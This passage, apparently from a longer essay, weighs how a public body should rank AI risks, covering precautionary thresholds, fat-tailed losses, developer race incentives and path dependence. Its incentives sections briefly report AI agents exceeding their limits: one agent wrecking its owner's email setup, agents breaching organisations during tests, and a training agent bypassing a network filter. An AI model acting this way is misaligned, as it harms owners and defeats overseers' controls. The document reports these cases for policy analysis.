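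The comparison with aviation is imperfect because one in 10 million is the risk per flight. At that rate, the world still has a serious accident about every four months, which is tolerable for aircraft but would not be for extinction. Someone applying the limit to AI would have to decide what counts as the equivalent of a flight, such as the release of each new model.

Price's argument is also a stronger reason to pay attention to a risk than to put it first. At 1%, loss of control is 100,000 times his limit. At 0.1% it would still be 10,000 times his limit, and well worth studying, but the surveillance programme would prevent over six times as many expected deaths as the loss-of-control programme.

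Physicists had to decide how small a risk of catastrophe was acceptable when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start a new particle collider on Long Island. Some people feared that its collisions might create a strangelet, a clump of "strange matter" that could convert the ordinary matter around it until it consumed the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes the laboratory's safety review of September 1999, which found that theory "firmly excluded" such a disaster. The reviewers added that if collisions like these could destroy a planet, cosmic rays would have done it long ago. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

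A second team calculated from astronomical evidence that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, which many people found reassuring. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and showed that it allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. The team had also claimed that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Over that time, which is 50 million ten-year runs, a bound of 2 in 100 million per run allows for a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

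Kent stresses that the team had calculated an upper limit and that the true risk could be far lower. He complains that nobody had asked beforehand what limit would be low enough. He argues that to match existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk should be no higher than about 10^−15 a year, even if we give no weight to future generations.

Probably no one could show that a risk is so small. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a safety argument may itself contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake can easily outweigh the tiny probability that the argument produces. Suppose there is 1 chance in 10,000 that the argument is wrong, and 1 chance in 10,000 of disaster if it is. That adds a 1 in 100 million chance of disaster, which is 10 million times Kent's limit. Similarly, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* notes that researchers often dismiss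 an idea that has a 1% chance of being right, but even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the question is whether an experiment could destroy the world. In practice, Kent's limit would forbid almost any experiment for which somebody could describe a route to catastrophe.

The collider's defenders had well-tested physics and a natural experiment billions of years old. AI developers have no comparable natural experiment, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI lacks the kind of established theory that engineers use to design nuclear reactors.

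They propose developing AI slowly enough to keep existential risk negligible, and give "under 0.001% per century" as an example. The table compares this with the other limits, including one that Kent attributes to the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above 3 in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the number up.

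| Who set the limit | Highest acceptable risk | Period | Expected deaths allowed among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 1 in 100,000 | A century | 80,000 |
| Compton, as reported | 3 in a million | The bomb tests | 24,000 |
| Price | 1 in 10 million | Not stated | 800 |
| Kent | 1 in 10^15 | A year | 0.000008 |

The limit of 0.001% is the loosest in the table, yet it is a tenth of Ord's estimate of all natural extinction risks. In the running example, the risk from AI is a thousand times the limit. Even if the effects of programmes like the loss-of-control one added up, it would take 9,990 of them to meet the limit. A limit like this makes more sense as a condition for building AI than as a guide to spending a budget.

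Critics object that a slow approach would delay enormous benefits. Some enthusiasts for rapid development reckon that humanity loses access to another galaxy with each year of delay. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humanity could lose all of them through extinction. If a billion galaxies are within reach, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion. This is a good answer to people who care mainly about the distant future, but a much weaker one to someone who may die before a cure arrives.

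### When the expected loss is infinite

The economist Martin Weitzman found a reason for precaution within the expected-harm method itself. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, presents a result that he called the dismal theorem. In simplified form, suppose that every loss is at least 1 unit and that

chance of a loss above x = x^(−a)

The number a determines how quickly the chance of a loss falls as the size of the loss increases. The chance of a loss above 100 is 1 in 10,000 if a is 2, 1 in 100 if a is 1, and 1 in 10 if a is 0.5. When a is above 1, the expected loss is a/(a − 1), so it is 2 units if a is 2. When a is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite.

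To see why, take a = 1. A loss between 2 and 4 units is half as likely as one between 1 and 2, but about twice as large, so the two ranges add the same amount to the expected loss, about 0.69 units. Every later doubling, starting with the range from 4 to 8, adds the same amount again, so the total grows without limit, as in the St Petersburg game.

Weitzman argues that ignorance can produce such "fat tails". A forecaster with few observations does not know how variable the climate is, and must allow that it may be far more variable than the record suggests. She must therefore assign extreme outcomes a higher probability, and Weitzman shows that learning from new data does not remove the fat tails. His full theorem also depends on how much people dislike catastrophic losses.

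William Nordhaus, another economist, accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concludes that the theorem holds only under special conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. In a related paper, he attributes the infinite expected loss to fat tails combined with unlimited exposure. A disaster cannot kill more people than exist, so losses have a ceiling and the expected loss is finite. The table shows the effect of a ceiling when one unit of loss is one death. The higher ceiling includes the future people from the earlier example, 1,000 for each person alive now.

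| a | Expected deaths, no ceiling | Ceiling of 8 billion | Ceiling of 8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Infinite | 24 | 31 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 179,000 | 5.7 million |

Nordhaus is right that the infinity disappears, and at a = 1 the ceiling makes little difference to the result. But at a = 0.5, raising the ceiling a thousandfold multiplies expected deaths by about 32, so the result depends heavily on whether future people count, a question data cannot settle.

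Economists can look for fat tails in climate forecasts. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimates how fat the tails are in three widely used climate-economy models. Two of the models do not support the theorem, and the third does mainly at low discount rates. A wider set of published estimates gives it qualified support. Nobody has a comparable body of estimates for AI disasters, so the value of a could be above or below 1.

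In any case, an infinite expected loss would not help the public body tell a useless programme from an excellent one, because the loss would remain infinite whether a programme removed 0.01% of it or 50%.

### Precautions with worst cases of their own

Precaution is also hard to apply when the precautions are themselves dangerous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident will probably burn more fossil fuel, which worsens global warming. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions has substantial costs too. A principle that forbids every serious risk would therefore paralyse governments, because it would forbid both action and inaction.

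The same difficulty arises with AI. Building advanced systems could lead to a loss of control. A pause would keep options open, but it could delay new medicines or give the lead to a more reckless country. Enforcing a worldwide pause might require the kind of surveillance in the middle row of the running example. Hendrycks and colleagues think enforcement could be less intrusive, because developers of the most advanced AI need specialised chips, which governments could track much as they track uranium.

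The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the precautionary principle by requiring precautions to be proportional to the threat. Proportionality partly requires consistency, which means that a version of the principle may not recommend a measure that it would also forbid. If officials object to AI because it has a plausible route to catastrophe, they must reject any remedy that also has one. Among the remedies that remain, Steel would choose those with the fewest harmful side effects.

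Compulsory outside audits would probably pass this test, since it is hard to see how they could cause a catastrophe, while a permanent global authority with access to every computer would probably fail it. Steel's reply therefore answers the charge of paralysis for moderate measures. But if moderate measures are too weak, and both building AI and stopping it could plausibly end in catastrophe, the test rules out both and the officials must find another way to decide.

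Maximin handles side effects particularly badly. Suppose a heavy-handed version of the loss-of-control programme raised the probability of entrenched surveillance from 20% to 22%. That would add 10,000 expected deaths, more than the 8,000 the programme prevents. An official following maximin would still fund it, because 500,000 deaths are fewer than 8 billion. Minimax regret, a related rule that compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the best alternative, at least takes account of what the body gives up.

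### From possible to plausible

Manson objects to the standard of evidence in what he calls the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a precaution. Turner and Hartzell compare his argument to a famous reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal thought people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. But for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to protect themselves. In the same way, any precaution against a catastrophe might cause one. A pause in AI development might leave humanity without the one system that could have stopped a pandemic, so the mere possibility of catastrophe counts equally for and against pausing.

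The usual answer is to require, as Gardiner and Hopster do, that the threat be realistic or plausible. This excludes the more fanciful stories, but Turner and Hartzell point out that someone must then decide how much evidence is enough. Every activity counts as a threat if the standard is too low, while too high a standard excludes the uncertain cases the principle's supporters designed it for. They conclude that making the principle precise makes it less plausible. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, generalises Martin Peterson's argument that a precise version is incoherent as a decision rule.

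A plausibility requirement also brings probability back in, since calling a threat plausible partly means it is not too improbable. This is awkward, but not contradictory, for a principle meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown. A doctor may not know whether the chance that a lump is cancerous is 2% or 20%, and still be sure that it is high enough to justify a biopsy.

In the running example, the requirement limits how often precaution would change the decision. Suppose the body treats a threat as plausible if its probability is at least 0.01%. Below that, the precautionary rule doesn't apply, and above 0.625% the expected-harm method already favours the loss-of-control programme, so the two methods disagree only between those figures. At 0.1%, for example, a body that guarded against the worst case would prevent 800 expected deaths instead of 5,000.

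## Giving weight to incentives and the concentration of power

The methods described so far start from a list of possible harms and leave out who gains by risking them. *Agents of Chaos*, the study of failures in AI agents, focuses on this question in its closing ethics statement. It describes an "alternative ethical perspective" on which the most urgent and tractable harms come mainly from powerful governments and companies deliberately using AI for their own ends, and less from systems that develop their own aims. Such institutions are already building AI into surveillance, information control, military forces and the automation of work, and competition, profit and rivalry between states push them to go further. *Agents of Chaos* therefore calls for priorities that reflect "present likelihood, structural incentives, and institutional path dependence" as well as the worst case.

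It also suggests that people may be unable to reduce other AI risks until they correct the imbalance of power over infrastructure, capital and information.

The study's experiments do not test these claims. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead AI agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers, and one agent wrecked its owner's email setup to protect a secret for somebody else. This is good evidence that the agents were unreliable, but a public body cannot use it to judge whether concentrated power matters more than loss of control. The email incident does show how hard it can be to assign blame, since the fault might lie with the person who made the request, the owner who left the agent's access open, the programmers who gave it unrestricted control, or the company that trained the model.

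### Harms without a culprit

People usually sort AI risks into misuse, where somebody acts unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that both labels direct attention to the last step in a long chain of causes. They propose adding a structural perspective, which examines how a technology changes people's situation and how that situation affects the way they build and use the technology.

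Their historical example is the First World War. European railways ran on interlocking schedules that forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped cause the war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it let one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing them. A war could then begin without any AI system taking part in the fighting.

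Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

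Sometimes there may be no one to blame for the harm. Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, imagine an AI model that forecasts a 20% fall in maize yields in a region that grows a tenth of the world's supply. The forecast is accurate, and the loss is only 2% of world output. But growers who see the forecast might hoard their maize, and exporting countries might ban sales, as several did in the 2008 food crisis. The resulting price rise would do the most harm to people who already struggle to buy food.

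### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) extends this way of thinking to existential catastrophe. The usual "decisive" hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent system leads to extinction or ruins humanity's prospects. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

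Her scenario is set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage. If this is a realistic route to catastrophe, people who work on present harms are also working on existential risk.

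In the running example, a small link of this kind would be enough to change the ranking. The surveillance programme lowers the probability of entrenched surveillance by one percentage point. Suppose such surveillance added a further chance, x, of a collapse that killed everyone. The programme would then prevent an extra

0.01 × x × 8 billion = 80 million × x

expected deaths. To catch up with the loss-of-control programme it needs an extra 3,000, so x would have to be only about 1 in 27,000. That makes the hypothesis worth taking seriously, but it is also a reason for caution, because nobody can tell 1 in 27,000 from 1 in 270,000 by inspecting a story about 2040.

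In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account governments respond by watching them more closely. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, organise and fight back, which might slow or reverse a dangerous trend.

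That makes an unopposed slide into collapse less plausible, though it does not make the future safe. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives, much as customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

### A race between two developers

Incentives can produce a risk that nobody wants, as in this simple invented model. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each has a 50% chance of winning. Either can raise its chance to 60% by skipping a safety test, provided the other does not skip. Each skipped test adds a 1% risk of a disaster in which each developer would lose 500 and the public would lose 100,000.

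A developer that skips gains 10% of 100, or 10. Its own expected loss from the added risk is 1% of 500, or 5. It therefore does better by skipping, whatever its rival does.

| Choice | Expected result for A | Expected result for B | Expected loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only A skips | 55 | 35 | 1,000 |
| Both skip | 40 | 40 | 2,000 |

When both skip, their chances of winning return to 50%, so neither has gained anything. Each bears an expected loss of 10 and the public bears 2,000. The developers together carry about 1% of the danger they create. (In the expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, too, the actors judged most responsible for addressing the risks were not the most exposed to them.)

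Neither developer in the model is malicious or misinformed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that in many such situations, changing one party's behaviour would leave the risk basically unchanged. That claim is too strong when there are only two developers, because one that always tested would halve the public's loss, but among a hundred developers it would lower the loss by only 1%. The careful developer would also win less often, and if losing meant going out of business, the careless ones would be more likely to survive.

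A penalty with an expected cost above 5 would make testing the better choice for both developers. Compensation paid after a disaster might not work as well. Developers' own loss would have to exceed 1,000 to deter them, and if 500 is everything a company owns, a court cannot collect more. Outside inspection before a disaster avoids this problem. The developers might welcome a rule that bound them both, because each expects 50 when both test and only 40 when both skip testing.

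Countries face the same difficulty, but no government above them can impose the penalty. Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary quoted by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage. A shared rule would need an agreed limit, a way to monitor compliance, and a credible punishment for breaking it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that countries sometimes manage this.

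### How incentives enter a ranking

Incentives can affect how we rank risks. They can be evidence of how likely a risk is, a cause that several risks share, a limit on which remedies anyone will carry out, or a reason to distrust advice from people with something to gain.

Incentives can serve as evidence of how likely a risk is. Suppose an official puts the chance of losing control at 0.5%, assuming that developers complete their safety tests. This is below the break-even point of 0.625%, so she ranks the surveillance programme first. She then learns that two developers have each skipped a test, which adds 0.1 percentage points per developer and raises her estimate to 0.7%. She now ranks the loss-of-control programme first, because at 0.7% it prevents 5,600 expected deaths, compared with 5,000 for the surveillance programme. Her ranking changed because she used incentives to correct her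 estimate, without giving them any special moral weight.

When risks share a cause, one remedy may reduce several of them. Competitive pressure could lead a company to release a voice-cloning tool before it can detect fraud, sell face recognition to a repressive government before a rival does, and skip tests on its most capable model. Compulsory audits would make each of these harder. In the running example, the audit programme is not the best option for any single risk, but it prevents an expected 190 + 2,000 + 4,000 = 6,190 deaths in total, more than the surveillance programme. A body that compared programmes one risk at a time would undervalue the audit programme.

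The audit programme still ranks second to the loss-of-control programme unless incentives also affect whether people carry out the remedies. Suppose the loss-of-control programme pays for new safety methods that companies may adopt or ignore, and the table's 0.01% applies only if they adopt them. If the chance of adoption is below about 77%, the programme prevents fewer than 6,190 expected deaths and the audit programme ranks first. Companies may also lobby against audits, and if this weakened the audits' effect by more than about 19%, the audit programme would rank below surveillance.

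### Which risks developers address

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about which remedies companies carry out. The researchers interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents, and asked each to rank five risks relevant to their own product. The developers prioritised risks that threatened the product. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether customers would use it, 12 failures after release and 11 breaches of regulations. Hardly any of these concerns were about people other than the company and its customers. The developers did not treat job losses or privacy as central concerns, although a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries had found both among the public's main worries about AI.

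Practical concerns discouraged many of them from acting on the risks they did see. Twenty-two said that safeguards added engineering costs, 12 that safeguards could make the agent perform worse, and nine that they were short of time. Fifteen described risks that seemed to be another team's responsibility or outside their own. One put off addressing the risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust because that belonged later on the product's "road map".

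Self-interest sometimes made developers more careful. They worked on data leaks and unreliable behaviour because they feared losing customers or breaking the law, and some gave higher priority to problems that nobody yet knew how to fix. The sample comes from a single company and consists of people who already had experience of addressing risks, so it is weak evidence of how often other developers neglect them. One important similarity to the race model is that these developers also responded to losses they expected to bear themselves.

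Research may follow a similar pattern. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for work on several kinds of harm. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with AI's effects on people's thinking or mental health. They found two on addiction to AI and none on the loss of skills through relying on it. A keyword search will miss some relevant work, but probably not enough to close such a large gap.

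They suggest five reasons for the pattern: regulation, commercial incentives, the fact that some harms are easier to identify, the appeal of problems where quick progress seems likely, and industry's influence over academic research. They admit that the list relies heavily on their own perceptions. The search results also can't show which reasons are responsible, since a researcher might avoid studying addiction because a company funds her laboratory or because a chatbot's long-term effects are very hard to measure.

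### Advice from people with something to gain

Chalkidis and Søgaard warn of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. A few companies hold most of the relevant data, money and expertise, so an official who wants advice on AI will often have to ask a company that the advice affects. This concentration also leaves fewer independent people to check what the company tells her.

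An official should ask whether a company would have given the same advice if the facts were different. Its advice may be true even though it has an interest in the outcome. Suppose the company would call its system safe 95% of the time if the system were safe, and 90% of the time if it were not. If the official began by thinking there was a 20% chance that the system was dangerous, the company's assurance should lower her estimate only to 19%. If the company instead admitted to a danger, her estimate should rise to 33%, because on these figures a company with a dangerous system is twice as likely to make that admission as a company with a safe one.

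Warnings can serve a company's interests too. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for binding regulation (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). The company might want this because the rules would also bind its rivals, as in the race model, or because an established firm can afford the paperwork better than a new one. The advice could be good in either case. The official can test it by asking whether the proposed rule would still make sense if a different company had suggested it. She should apply the same test to campaigners and safety researchers, whose funding may depend on how seriously people take the harm they study.

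### Counting an incentive once

Someone who thinks incentives deserve extra weight can easily count them twice. An official might raise her estimate of the probability of losing control from 1% to 2% because developers are racing. The loss-of-control programme would then prevent 16,000 expected deaths. If she then doubled that figure because the risk is "structural", she would get 32,000, but her 2% estimate already includes the effect of the race.

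The same incentive can properly affect two quantities. A race may make a disaster more likely and companies less willing to adopt a remedy. But if the table's 0.01% already allows for companies that ignore the new safety methods, the official should not reduce it again. An expert who gives a 1% chance of disaster may also have had the race in mind, so the official needs to ask what the expert assumed before adjusting the figure.

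Adding a separate row for "structural risk" to the body's table would cause the same problem, because the deaths in that row would mostly come from fraud, surveillance and loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) covers race dynamics and collective action problems in a separate section from misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which is a sensible arrangement for a ranking too. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that one could reserve the term for risks with especially important structural causes, but that this category would have vague boundaries. Most real failures mix bad intentions, incompetence and incentives, as in the Uber crash.

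### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested the structural view. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

This is close to what the race model predicts. If a developer is so far ahead that skipping a test would raise its chance of winning only from 95% to 98%, it runs the test, because skipping would gain it 3 and lose it 5. A developer without such a lead skips the test.

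Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training later in the year. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

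OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it would pause all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October.

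These decisions count against the claim that a company in a race cannot stop. They fit better with the weaker claim that companies respond to their own expected losses. If a developer raises its estimate of the risk added by skipping a test from one percentage point to more than two, its expected loss exceeds the 10 it hopes to gain, and it does better by testing even if its rival does not. A public break-in could easily raise a company's estimate by that much. But waiting for an incident is a poor safeguard against a disaster that nobody can undo.

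On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so by itself it does not change the payoffs in the race model. It could still change behaviour if an auditor's criticism drove away enough of a company's customers or investors. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but the appointment does not make the companies' promises enforceable.

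New York's RAISE Act, which sets binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Whether it deters violations will depend on how likely the state is to catch them and how much they then cost the company.

### Whether structural claims can be tested

Structural incentives may seem able to explain anything if they explain both the dropped pledge and the later pauses. A sceptic could say that supporters of this account blame the race whenever a company takes a risk and say it is protecting its reputation whenever it holds back. The investor Marc Andreessen makes a similar complaint about existential risk. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction, he argues that claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science.

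The complaint is fair against a vague appeal to "the system". The race model makes more definite predictions, which researchers could record before they collect the evidence. It predicts that developers with close rivals will skip more tests than clear leaders. It also predicts that a penalty larger than the gain from skipping tests will change their behaviour, while a token fine will not, and that companies will spend more on dangers to their customers than on equally serious dangers to strangers. If careful comparisons found none of these patterns, the public body should stop adjusting its estimates for competition. So far the evidence consists mostly of interviews at one company and a few months of public decisions, which supports a modest adjustment at most.

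Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is harder to test, because a society might weaken for decades before anything triggered a collapse. She leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work. Researchers can still test parts of the hypothesis, such as whether surveillance makes people afraid to speak or whether one failure spreads to other systems. Evidence for those parts would justify giving more weight to the harms themselves, but it would not establish that they lead to irreversible collapse, which is what would make the risk existential.

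### Spreading power without spreading danger

*Agents of Chaos* calls for decentralisation, accountability and safeguards against the consolidation of technological power in its ethics statement. But decentralisation can make misuse worse. If thousands of groups can run a powerful model without supervision, a criminal or terrorist has more chances to obtain it, and no single company can withdraw it after discovering a danger.

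More developers can also mean a more dangerous race. If ten developers each skipped a test and added 1% to the risk, the public's expected loss would be 10,000 instead of 2,000. A single developer with no rivals would be certain of the prize and would gain nothing by skipping the test. Competition and concentration are both on the statement's list of problems, but reducing one may increase the other. A monopolist might test its systems carefully and then use them to watch its critics or dictate terms to a government. If nobody could remove the monopolist, the result could be a form of lock-in.

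A public body can partly avoid this dilemma by spreading authority over AI more widely than access to it. Outside auditors, courts, legislatures and workers can have some power to stop a dangerous project without having a copy of the model. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues similarly suggest that the developer of their imagined crop forecasts share them with appropriate bodies under agreed conditions rather than sell them to the highest bidder.

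The audit programme fits this approach, but inspectors who could copy a model might leak it, and a government that appointed all the inspectors would gain power over every developer at once. Several independent inspectorates that could see test results but not take the model away would reduce both dangers, though they would cost more and might miss faults that only unrestricted access would reveal.

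## Giving weight to decisions that are hard to reverse

A monopolist that nobody can remove would be an extreme case of path dependence, in which early choices limit later ones. Milder cases are common. A city that orders a network of AI cameras could cancel the order within a month for a small fee, but after ten years the police and the courts may depend on the cameras. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, notes that AI relies on vast infrastructure and complex supply chains, which are hard and expensive to change once in place.

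A public body therefore needs to know how large each risk is and how long the opportunity to reduce it will last.

### Why early choices matter more

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains path dependence with an urn of coloured balls, following the economist Brian Arthur. The urn starts with one red ball and one white one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white, so the second draw has a two-thirds chance of being red.

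The share of red eventually settles, but nobody can predict where. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share is equally likely, and the average is one half. The table shows how that average changes if someone forces a single draw to be red.

| Draw forced to be red | Expected final share of red |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1st | 66.7% |
| 10th | 54.2% |
| 100th | 50.5% |

These figures are easy to work out because the expected final share of red balls always equals the current share. After a forced first draw, two of the three balls are red. By the hundredth draw, the urn holds 101 balls, so adding one more barely changes the share. Someone starting then would have to force about 50 red draws in a row to have the same effect as the first forced draw.

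In Arthur's urn, the colour of the first ball added matters because it changes the odds of every later draw. If a coin toss decided the colour of each added ball, fixing the first ball's colour would make almost no difference to a full urn. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) applied the same reasoning to technologies that improve as more people adopt them. It showed that chance events could lock an economy into a technology that was not necessarily the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies could not easily dislodge it.

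Railways are a simple example because, according to the economic history entry *Path Dependence*, a track gauge is worth more to a railway if connecting lines use the same one. Jedlička notes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and that the Union's victory sped up the spread of the eventual standard.

### Why institutions stay on a path

Pierson takes four causes of path dependence from Arthur's work on technology, and all of them could apply to a police force that installs automated surveillance. High set-up costs encourage the force to keep using what it has built, since adding another district is cheap and a different approach would mean starting again. Learning makes officers better at using the system. Coordination makes the system more valuable as courts and neighbouring forces connect to it. Expectations give agencies that think it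 will become the standard a reason to join early, which helps to make it the standard.

People often call the first of these causes "sunk costs", but Pierson avoids the term because economists use it for past spending that should not affect a decision. The existing cameras are relevant to the decision, since they still work and replacing them would require new money.

Political decisions can also become hard to reverse because winners can use their authority to rewrite the rules in their favour. A small advantage may then grow until opponents give up. For example, a government that can read its critics' messages can break up a campaign against surveillance before many people join.

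Pierson argues that mistakes are also harder to correct in politics than in markets. Voters find it difficult to tell which policy caused which result. Changing course hurts politicians now, while the benefits may come when somebody else is in office. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to deal with Social Security's long-term finances because he did not want to waste political capital on another person's problem in 2010. Lawmakers may even make their own policies hard to change so that rivals cannot undo them after an election.

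But governments can sometimes move everybody to a new path at once, as Britain did when it switched to metric units. Pierson considers this a fairly easy case because switching was cheap and the main difficulty was getting people to do it together.

### How common harmful lock-in is

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) argue that economists have exaggerated the problem of path dependence. A choice can have lasting effects and do no harm, like a childhood decision to part one's hair on the left. It can also turn out badly even though nobody could have known better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis think path dependence shows that a market has failed only if a better option was available, people knew or could have found out about it, and the gain would have exceeded the cost of switching.

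They examine the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Sony's Betamax. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS machines arrived in the summer of 1977 and outsold Betamax within months. The formats were very similar, but the larger VHS cassette held longer recordings, which buyers wanted more than a compact cassette. This history contradicts the usual story that VHS was inferior and won because of an early lead.

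Liebowitz and Margolis also explain how markets can escape a bad start. Suppose two towns compete for firms, and firms earn more in either town as others join them. The first firm would earn more in town A, but a hundred firms would earn more in town B. A company that owned all the land in B could subsidise the early arrivals and recover the money later through higher rents. In their example, it could profitably spend up to 2,090 on subsidies, while the owner of A could spend only 1,450. The better town should therefore win if somebody owns it and knows its prospects.

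This is a good reason to doubt that the world will be stuck with whichever AI product leads today, but not to be relaxed about surveillance. People defending a free press or civil liberties can't fund a campaign now by patenting them or selling shares in their future benefits. Pierson makes the same point about institutions in general. In a later entry, the critics Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets, but add that less is known about lock-in outside markets.

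Their objection does suggest that anyone who warns of lock-in should be able to say who would want to reverse the decision later and what would stop them.

### Which programme to fund first

Path dependence can change the public body's priorities even if its estimates of the risks stay the same. Suppose the body has narrowed its choice to the surveillance and loss-of-control programmes. It can fund each only once, one now and the other in a few years.

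Both programmes do less good if they start late. The surveillance programme would prevent 5,000 expected deaths if it started now, but only 1,000 if it started after governments had signed contracts and trained their staff. For the loss-of-control programme, the number would fall from 8,000 to 4,800, because some safety methods are easier to build into systems from the start.

| Order | Prevented by the first programme | Prevented by the second | Total |
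|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, then loss of control | 5,000 | 4,800 | 9,800 |
| Loss of control, then surveillance | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

If the body will eventually fund work on both risks, it should start with the one where delay would result in more deaths. Delaying work on surveillance would result in 4,000 more deaths, and delaying work on loss of control would result in 3,200. Starting with surveillance therefore prevents 800 more deaths, even though loss of control ranks first on expected harm.

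The result depends on q, the probability that the second budget arrives in time to be useful. Starting with surveillance prevents 5,000 + 4,800q expected deaths and starting with loss of control prevents 8,000 + 1,000q, so surveillance should come first only if q is above about 79%. A body that might lose its funding at the next election, or that thinks dangerous AI may arrive before its next budget, should probably fund the loss-of-control programme first. That programme should also come first if waiting would reduce its effect by more than half, but nobody has good measurements of how quickly either opportunity is closing.

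Whether a harm is irreversible is therefore a separate question from whether the opportunity to prevent it is closing. Extinction is completely irreversible, but people may have years in which to reduce the risk of it. A surveillance system could in principle be dismantled at any time, yet it may be easiest to prevent this year. As with incentives, an official who has already allowed for delay in her estimates should not give a risk extra weight for being "irreversible".

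### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that decision-makers who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to make irreversible choices than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests. They should also give weight to the option value of holding back, which is the benefit of being able to choose later with better information.

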